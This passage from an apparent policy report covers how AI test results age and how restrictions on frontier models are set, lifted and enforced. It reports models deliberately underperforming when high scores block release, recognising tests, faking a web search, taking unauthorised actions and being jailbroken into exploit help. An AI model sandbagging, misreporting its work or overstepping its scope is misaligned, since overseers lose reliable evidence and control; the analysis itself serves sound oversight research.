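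The categories can also hide differences. A student's question about network security and a criminal's may both count as "programming help", so the proportion of each could change without affecting the category's total. Finer categories would reveal this but need more data. According to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, a small sample from actual use can't put a numerical limit on how far that use is from the test data without assumptions about what the documents can be like.

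Uses that don't exist yet are even harder to account for. Suppose another company releases a program next month that connects the model to corporate servers, and it soon accounts for 10% of traffic. If the old test included nothing like it, the distance between the tested uses and current uses is at least 10%, but no sample collected before the release could have shown this. A developer can only assume a limit on how fast new uses will grow and check whether that limit holds.

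### How quickly results age

Thomas and colleagues measured how much predictions of a model's test scores worsen with age. They ran 19 open-source models on 12 benchmarks whose questions have dates, in fields such as medicine, law, patents and software flaws. They grouped each model's scores by question date and used the score from one period to predict the score in a later one. For example, a model's score on questions from 2018 served as a one-year-old prediction for 2019 and a four-year-old prediction for 2022. Each model stayed the same, so the changes in its score came from the questions and how well its training had prepared it for them.

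Predictions from older scores were less accurate. The errors grew steadily as the gap rose from one year to eight, and a finer analysis showed the same pattern from one month to 48. Results did not suddenly become useless at any age, but the largest errors grew the most. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the result aged from 1 month to 12.

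Most benchmarks pool questions from many years into one score. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the average error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and forecasting methods that used the trend did even better.

A developer also can't assume that any error in an old result will be on the cautious side. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found that both did better on more recent news questions but worse on more recent scientific papers, where the task was to match citations to their sources.

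None of the 12 benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. The closest are two that ask a model to classify the cause and severity of known software flaws, which is much easier than breaking into a network. The benchmarks also have thousands of questions, whereas with 75 network runs, statistical error would hide a small change over time. And people who write ordinary exam questions don't look for ways to get past a model's safeguards.

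Recent results are probably preferable for dangerous capabilities too, but the rate at which LiveCodeBench results age doesn't apply. An unchanged model could become more dangerous within a day if someone posts a working attack, or less dangerous over a year as companies repair the flaws it can exploit. The LiveCodeBench figures therefore can't justify a 12-month expiry date, or any other, for a hacking test.

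OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers evidence closer to safety decisions. The company replayed old conversations with a new model to forecast how often the model would misbehave, then separated the errors caused by outdated conversations from those caused by an imperfect copy of the working environment. With a perfect copy, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2.

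For these releases, then, an unrealistic environment caused more problems than changes in what users asked. But the main analysis covered only ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers and file attachments, and the releases all fell within about seven months. OpenAI warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### When the model recognises the test

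In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, studied an experimental stretch of training for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at general capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, which included no alignment tasks. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) restates this result.

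The post also describes an experiment in which researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain level would block its release. The model's reasoning about the test increased during training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. When high scores blocked release, the finished o3 deliberately scored low in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. A trigger rule creates the same incentive because it restricts a model for scoring high, so testers shouldn't tell the model the threshold.

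Newer models recognise tests more reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the scores don't measure whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

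The difference was even clearer in OpenAI's deployment study, where separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's work and classified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When OpenAI tested the model by replaying real conversations instead, the share classified as tests was much closer to that 5.4%.

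These results also put a minimum on the total variation distance between tests and real conversations. If a detector flags 98.9% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations, the distance is at least 0.935, because it can't be smaller than the difference between those two rates. The general bound is then useless, since it would allow almost any failure rate in use. Most of this distance may still be harmless, because exam-style formatting matters only if it changes the model's behavior.

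If the model does behave differently when it recognises a test, a clean result can be almost worthless. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. After 300 clean runs, the usual calculation puts its failure rate below 1%. But it didn't recognise about three of those runs as tests, and three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% when it doesn't think it is being tested.

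Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it mentioned tests less. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several other experiments. In one, the size and direction of the effect of similar adjustments on safety-related behaviour varied by model. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

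The size of the effect probably differs from model to model, so a developer has to measure it on its own models. Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test isn't enough, because the model may recognise a test without writing so, and training can make the mentions disappear. In one test in OpenAI's post, reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the experimental stage and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had only stopped writing about being watched.

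Testers can also directly alter a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A trigger rule should treat such a result as unresolved, even if the model showed no bad behaviour.

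If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a bad result much less on a capability test than on a test of how the model chooses to behave. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. But a model might choose to do something in a simulation because nobody could get hurt, which Li and colleagues list among the ways that recognition can distort a result.

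### What a guarantee under drift can promise

Some statistical methods stay valid while the model and its inputs change. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) design one for specialist models inside a single organisation. Their main example is a hospital that updates its medical assistant every week and has agreed that no more than 5% of the answers it releases will fail an automatic check for errors such as a wrong dose.

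The method takes a confidence score for each answer and releases the answer only if the score passes a cut-off. An automatic checker then marks the answer right or wrong. The method keeps a running total of evidence for each of 15 possible cut-offs, much as a confidence sequence does, and uses the most permissive cut-off that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports none of them, the method releases nothing.

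With high probability, the following then holds at every moment, not just on average over the long run:

failure rate among released answers ≤ agreed limit + drift allowance + sampling allowance

The sampling allowance shrinks as the hospital releases more answers, but the drift allowance doesn't, because it is the hospital's assumption about how much the failure rate can change within a period. With a limit of 5%, a drift allowance of 2 points and a sampling allowance of 1 point, the method guarantees a failure rate of at most 8%. If the failure rate changes by more than the hospital assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

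Khosravi and Huo tried the method on 16 deliberately difficult arrangements of test questions, repeating each 10 times. The method's failure rate never exceeded the limit, whereas releasing every answer exceeded it in all 16. But the method released no answers in 9 of the arrangements. The paper's abstract says it kept releasing answers in every setting, which the paper's own table of these results contradicts. The method did better in five trials with models that really were learning between rounds. It stayed within the limit in all 100 repetitions and released at least half of the answers, though the limits were loose, from 15% to 40%.

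Refusing to act is often the right response to drift, and a developer could likewise restrict a model whenever the evidence about it runs out. But the guarantee depends on a checker that quickly marks each answer right or wrong. A hospital can check a dose against a rule within seconds, whereas a developer may never learn that someone used its model's advice to make a weapon. Tightening the cut-off afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. The guarantee also limits only how often failures happen, so a catastrophic answer counts the same as a minor error.

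These methods therefore suit frequent, checkable failures, such as a filter letting through a forbidden answer. They can't keep an old result on network attacks or biological weapons valid. But one version discards its old evidence at preset times and starts collecting again, and a trigger rule can do the same.

### Expiry dates, warning signals and fresh samples

A policy can give each test result an expiry date. If the developer hasn't retested the model by then, it must treat the old result as unresolved and can no longer use it to clear the model. The reporting schedules of Anthropic and the EU Code already require developers to revisit their evidence, but an expiry date also sets the consequence of not doing so.

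The developer could choose the date by dividing the remaining margin by the expected rate of change. The model in the example has an upper bound of 8.2%, which is 1.8 points below the line. If its success rate on newly built networks can rise by 0.3 points a month, the result lasts six months. That rate is hard to measure because, with 75 runs a month, the standard error of each monthly score is about 2 points. The developer would need thousands of runs to detect such a slow change. It could instead track completed steps, or choose a cautious date by judgement and state that it used judgement.

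Thomas and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect when a score has become stale instead of updating benchmarks at fixed intervals. Signals from actual use can help detect this, provided the policy lists them in advance.

| Signal | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| A category's share of use passes a preset level | Reweight the old result, and retest if the bound crosses the line |
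| A new kind of use reaches 1% of traffic | Test it, because the old result doesn't cover it |
| The same attack gets past the safeguards on several accounts | Repeat the safeguard tests with that attack and variations of it |
| The model recognises tests far more often than it mistakes real use for a test | Treat clean results as unresolved until more realistic tests confirm them |

Suppose a category makes up 1% of use, and each week staff classify a random sample of 1,000 conversations. If the policy requires a retest when at least 17 fall into the category, chance alone will trigger one about every nine months. If the category's share doubles to 2%, the rule will trigger a retest within a week 78% of the time and within two weeks 95% of the time. The rule is much less effective at detecting skilled attackers, who may be too few to appear in any sample. A developer that has published its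 model's weights can't see most of the use, so it has to rely more on expiry dates.

Retesting also needs fresh cases, because repeating the same 1,000 prompts would only confirm the old result. For ordinary use, a developer can draw them from recent conversations. OpenAI's forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when it used its own recent data and 2.44 when it used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat also had different users, so age may not explain the whole gap. After each release, OpenAI repeats the same measurements on real traffic, which shows how accurate the forecast was and provides a starting point for the next one. For the network test, creating fresh cases requires rebuilding the networks with the software and defences that companies use now.

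Fresh runs shouldn't automatically replace the old ones. If the real rate has moved by only one percentage point, 75 old runs give a better estimate than 15 new ones, which have a standard error of more than 4 points. The advantage of recent results in Thomas and colleagues' study came from benchmarks large enough for chance to matter little. A policy could let a developer combine old and new runs if none of the signals has appeared and the old result hasn't expired. Otherwise, it could require a full set of new runs.

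In the example, the result expires after six months, and the developer needs 29 clean runs on rebuilt networks to clear the model again. If the model succeeds in one of the 29 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 15.3%, and the result is again unresolved. Unlike in the first round of testing, the developer's customers are already using the model.

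## Making the restriction binding

In the example, the model succeeded once in 29 new runs. That result is unresolved and customers are already using the model, so the policy requires provisional restrictions. The developer has to choose restrictions that suit the result, and somebody has to make sure the developer applies them even if customers complain and a competitor launches the same week.

### Matching the restriction to the result

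| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to vetted customers | Misuse by anonymous users | Misuse by a vetted customer, or by someone who steals an account |
| Disabling a function | Attacks that depend on that function | Attacks that use other functions |
| Withholding the weights | Copying, retraining and removal of safeguards | Misuse through the developer's own service |
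| Limiting internal use | Harm caused by the model or by staff inside the company | Theft of the stored weights |
| Pausing training | Further growth in ability | Everything the existing model can already do |

The right restriction depends on which test conditions produced the score. If the model takes over networks only when it can work unattended for a day, the developer can cap sessions at an hour and repeat the test under that cap. If the model succeeds no matter how short the session is, the developer should limit access to customers it has vetted.

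Vetting customers gives little protection when the danger comes from the model's own choices, because an honest customer could set off an attack by accident. AISI saw supply-chain attacks of this kind from GPT-6 Astra. After a result like that, the restriction should limit the model's network access, including inside the company.

Anthropic used several of these restrictions in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in July. The pause kept those models from becoming more capable but had no effect on the models Anthropic was already selling.

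### Whether the developer can undo a release

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off within hours. This stops attackers from using the model again, though it doesn't undo past attacks or delete exploits they have saved. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. The evidence needed for a release should therefore depend on how long a mistake would last.

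Suppose the developer would notice serious misuse on its servers and withdraw the model after a month, whereas attackers could use published weights for two years before defences made them useless. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do 24 times as much harm as releasing it on the developer's servers. If a dangerous release on the servers is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. For publishing the weights, the ratio is 456 (19 × 24), so the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

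If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the model's original result of 2 completions in 75 runs leaves a 1.5% chance that the real rate is above 10%. That chance falls between the two thresholds, so the developer could sell access to the model but shouldn't publish its weights. With no completions, 28 runs would be enough to sell access and 58 to publish the weights. The real gap between these requirements is wider, because retraining can also make the worst-case setting more dangerous.

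Internal use of a model can be hard to undo. If a company lets a model write training data or code for its successor and later finds that the model was sabotaging the work, switching the model off leaves that work in place. A training pause is the easiest restriction to reverse, since the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint and loses only time. While a test result is unresolved, a strict restriction that can soon be lifted is usually better than an irreversible, permissive release.

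### Who decides and who may override

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This is an ordinary way to run a company, but it gives the final decision to executives who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates.

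A better arrangement would make it easy to restrict a model and hard to loosen a restriction. One designated person, such as the head of security, could restrict a model immediately, without asking anyone. Loosening a restriction would require two signatures, one from an executive and one from someone who gains nothing from the launch. Suppose each signer would approve 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, both would approve 4% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones, so requiring two signatures would block more dangerous models but also hold up more safe ones. In practice, both signers would read the same test report and its errors would affect both decisions, so the second signature would help less.

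Evaluators embedded in the company could provide the second signature if they have enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting such evaluators in, but thinks both companies have withheld some of the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Whoever decides, the developer should keep a record that lets an outsider reconstruct the decision. It should contain:

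- the version of the rule in force when testing began, and a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint
- every round of testing, with the settings and scores
- the restriction that the rule required and the one that the developer applied
- if those differ, who overrode the rule, their reasons, any objections from staff, and the date on which the override ends

An override of the rule needs an end date because otherwise it replaces the rule indefinitely. The developer may have to keep some test details secret, but it can disclose the override without helping attackers.

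### Changing the rule to fit the result

Suppose a later version of the model completes 4 of 75 runs. The exact upper bound is 11.8%, so the result is unresolved. The developer could clear the model without another run by raising the trigger line to 12% or by lowering the required confidence from 95% to 85%. It could also discard two of those four runs because their networks had an unrealistic flaw, which would lower the bound to 8.4%. An engineer could defend any of these changes in good faith, but the developer would be considering them only because the model hadn't passed.

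A policy can prevent this by applying a loosened rule only to models whose testing hasn't begun. If testers find a real fault in a test, they can repair it and run it again, with the model restricted in the meantime. Changes that tighten the rule can take effect at once.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a commitment to halt scaling or deployment. According to PC Gamer, earlier versions had committed the company to do so if a model approached a dangerous capability before adequate safeguards were ready.

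In its announcement, Anthropic said that capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had also hoped that governments would act once models reached the thresholds, but they had moved slowly.

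Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels would require. It cited a RAND report that found protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company could have kept its commitment by defining those safeguards to be easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The new version instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its published safety goals are not hard commitments.

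The ambiguity is a poor reason for dropping the pause, because a policy can specify what happens when a result is unresolved. Anthropic's policy did so, and the company followed it with Claude Opus 4. The argument about safeguards is stronger. If no company could meet the requirement, the old rule would have stopped Anthropic indefinitely while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic warns in its new policy that this could leave the world less safe. Critics replied that a company that no longer has to be able to pause will stop preparing to do so, and may be unable to pause when it needs to. They also objected that the new policy has no fixed test a model must pass before release.

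Since dropping the commitment, Anthropic has paused some training and held back some releases, but it chose when to start and end each pause. A commitment matters most when a company would rather not pause, and the February revision left those cases to Anthropic's discretion.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, it may do so only if the overall level of risk doesn't increase. OpenAI has also promised to confirm that the risks have changed and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

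The condition about overall risk is hard to apply, however. Suppose criminals already make 1,000 attacks a year with the rival's model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and some of those criminals switched to its model, the number of attacks wouldn't change. But if its model also attracted people who couldn't use the rival's, there might be 100 more. OpenAI would have to estimate the increase before the release, with almost no data and a commercial interest in a low figure.

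A safer exception would require an outside tester to confirm the rival's score on the same test, and it would end when the rival added safeguards. It would also leave the trigger line unchanged, so the public could still see that the model had crossed it.

### Three models restricted without a published score

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

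The law firm Steptoe traces the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. That success doesn't show how much the model would help a real attacker, or whether the attacker could get the same help from another model.

A published rule might have led to a different restriction. It could have required government testers to run the network test with the jailbreak in place and to restrict the model if it could take over more than 10% of networks. With ten copies of the network, 30 runs would have taken three days. If no run had completed the test, the government would have had little reason to shut the model down for nearly three weeks, while twelve completed runs would have given the public a clear reason for the shutdown. The rule could also have matched the restriction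 to the danger, for example by disabling the analysis of other people's code for unverified users. Restricting by nationality is a poor substitute, because the order as written would have let an American criminal keep using the model.

A government can publish the trigger line, the amount of testing and the restriction that follows while keeping the test tasks secret. This answers the objection that publishing the rules could expose secret evidence or help a developer train its model to do badly on the test.

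The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI limited the model's release. A common rule would have let both companies and their competitors predict which future models would face the same treatment. Without one, even a company that wanted to cooperate couldn't know how much safety work would be enough. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) described US policy as still a mess after the controls on Fable ended.

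In the third case, OpenAI restricted its own model, announcing on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which is a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

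A stated rule probably wouldn't have changed this decision, but it would have shown how far the model was from passing. Suppose OpenAI allowed unauthorised actions in at most 1 of 1,000 ordinary tasks. To clear the model with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 tasks with no unauthorised actions, or about 6,300 with two. A model that took unauthorised actions in ten of 3,000 tasks would clearly fail, however persistent it was on difficult tasks. Without a stated limit, the company could accept a few more unauthorised actions in the next version in return for less laziness, and outsiders wouldn't know that it had lowered its standard.

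### What the law compels

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission is not required to use these powers, whatever a model scores on a test. Under the Code of Practice, providers still choose their own tests and risk tiers.

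California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer could also legally raise a trigger line, because the law lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

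*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The evidence that companies disclose should help lawmakers write better rules later.

The same report lists New York and Illinois among the states that have adopted similar frameworks. The Illinois law is SB 315. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits that ban and follows California's law more closely.

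A duty to follow one's own policy can discourage precise policies. Suppose one developer's framework requires it to restrict any model that completes more than 10% of network tests, while another's requires it only to consider test results before a release. Both developers' models score 20%, and both are released without restrictions. Only the first developer has broken California law. A lawyer would advise it to remove the 10% limit from its framework. If the law itself required restrictions at a set score, the same requirement would apply to both developers, however they worded their frameworks.

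Companies can also keep stricter commitments out of the legal document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for SB 53 and the EU Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI writes in the new document that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which is hard to violate because "may" permits the assessment without requiring it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. A separate legal document isn't necessarily evasive, because companies have to answer different questions for different regulators. But a regulator who wants to enforce a trigger line should first check which document contains it.

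Other laws can make a company's statements about its restrictions partly binding. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its October share prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to be accurate, but this liability doesn't oblige it to delay anything.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

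Press reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed when its chief executive published his second essay on pacing in November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, mentions only a delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens with a paused release and gives six weeks as the length of that pause.

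The essay shows that Anthropic did both. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei writes that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing. The six-week delay was a separate measure, which moved the start of pretraining for the next model from November to January. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the release pause either began later or didn't cover them.

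The release pause at least has a sensible condition for ending, which is that the classifiers meet a standard. But the passage doesn't state the standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether a later release met it.

Amodei wants legislation to require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and before each release. Government agencies or outside organisations they license would have to test the models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the enforcement part of the proposal, under which the government could block commercial releases, internal use and frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

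Amodei also proposes that authorities stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to CyberScoop, he prefers this approach to limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, because it rewards them for making their models safer.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, prefers the computing limit. He thinks contested judgement calls about which models to block are unavoidable with today's risk assessment. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Mowshowitz worries that tests and audits will have no binding consequences, and he wants Anthropic to explain how a law could create them.

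Both criticisms point to what the proposal lacks. An administrative process settles who decides and how a company can appeal, but not which test results are unacceptable. Officials would still have to argue about that for each model while its developer pressed to launch it. If the agency published the threshold for restricting a model and the required level of confidence beforehand, the argument about each model could focus on whether the test was sound.

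According to a model from Lifland's group, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to improve later ones would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These are uncertain forecasts from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to its effect if other work continues.

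### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

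log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower number means better predictions. The table shows the values OpenAI disclosed for its main evaluation text, as The Free Press Journal reports them in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
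|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He left the first limit and its milestone to an industry standard.

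A threshold like this has advantages over the network test. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity would stop training even if nobody had thought of the dangerous ability. Chance would also hardly affect the measurement, because developers can use millions of tokens instead of 75 runs.

Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Companies use different evaluation texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress outside pretraining, most importantly step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A model could therefore stay at 0.76 while further training raised its score on the network test from 2% to 20%. A company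 under pressure could also report its results on a harder text. To prevent that, regulators would need to have every company tested on the same hidden text.

Perplexity therefore works better as an alert line than as a trigger line. It can show that a new model needs fuller testing, including for dangers that nobody has listed, but a high value doesn't show that the model is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than computing power, since developers keep learning to get more from the same amount.

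In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also in November, OpenAI described safety reviews that instead tie restrictions to stages of a model's life. A model can't move on to internal use or release until it passes, which is a sound default. But the reviewers need to set the pass mark before they see the results.

### What should lift a restriction

Suppose a developer requires 29 clean runs to clear a model initially, but only 15 to lift a restriction. A model with a real success rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing the first test. If it fails, it has a 21% chance of passing the easier one, so its overall chance of release is about 24%. The easier test therefore becomes the real standard for release, and the restriction does little more than delay it.

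Even if both tests require 29 clean runs, the overall chance of error is 9%, because the model gets two attempts. The policy could allow each later attempt only a 1% chance of error. The developer would then need 44 clean runs, or 64 runs with one completion allowed. This will keep some safe models restricted for longer.

More testing alone will rarely justify lifting a well-founded restriction. If a model completed 7 of 30 runs and hasn't changed, those completions still count. The developer would need 99 further runs without a completion to bring the upper bound on the completion rate below 10%, and even a model with a true rate of 5% would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Lifting the restriction therefore usually requires a change in something other than the number of runs, and the new evidence should address that change.

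| What changed | Evidence that should lift the restriction |
|---|---|
| The developer added a filter | Attackers with the policy's full budget can't get past it |
| The developer trained the ability out of the model | A full worst-case test, including attempts to train the ability back in |
| Testers found a fault in the test | A full set of new runs on the repaired test |
| Companies fixed the flaws that the model exploits | A full set of new runs on networks with the updated software |

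The return of Fable 5 fits the first row. The government had acted because there was a way around the model's safeguards, so Anthropic built a new filter and the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested it. Steptoe adds that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. Those promises may help with the next model, but they aren't evidence that this one had become safe. Outsiders can't tell how many attacks the filter had to stop, because no pass mark was published.

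A narrower restriction remained after the order was lifted. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's warning that the new safeguards would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. This is much less disruptive than losing the model altogether, and a developer can gradually reduce the false flags as it learns which blocked requests were safe.

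Most restrictions should end in stages. In the running example, the developer could respond to the unresolved result by disabling unattended sessions for everyone except vetted customers. If 44 new runs then produced no completions, it would restore those sessions for everyone. It would still keep the weights private, because runs on its own setup don't show what the model could do after someone else had retrained it.
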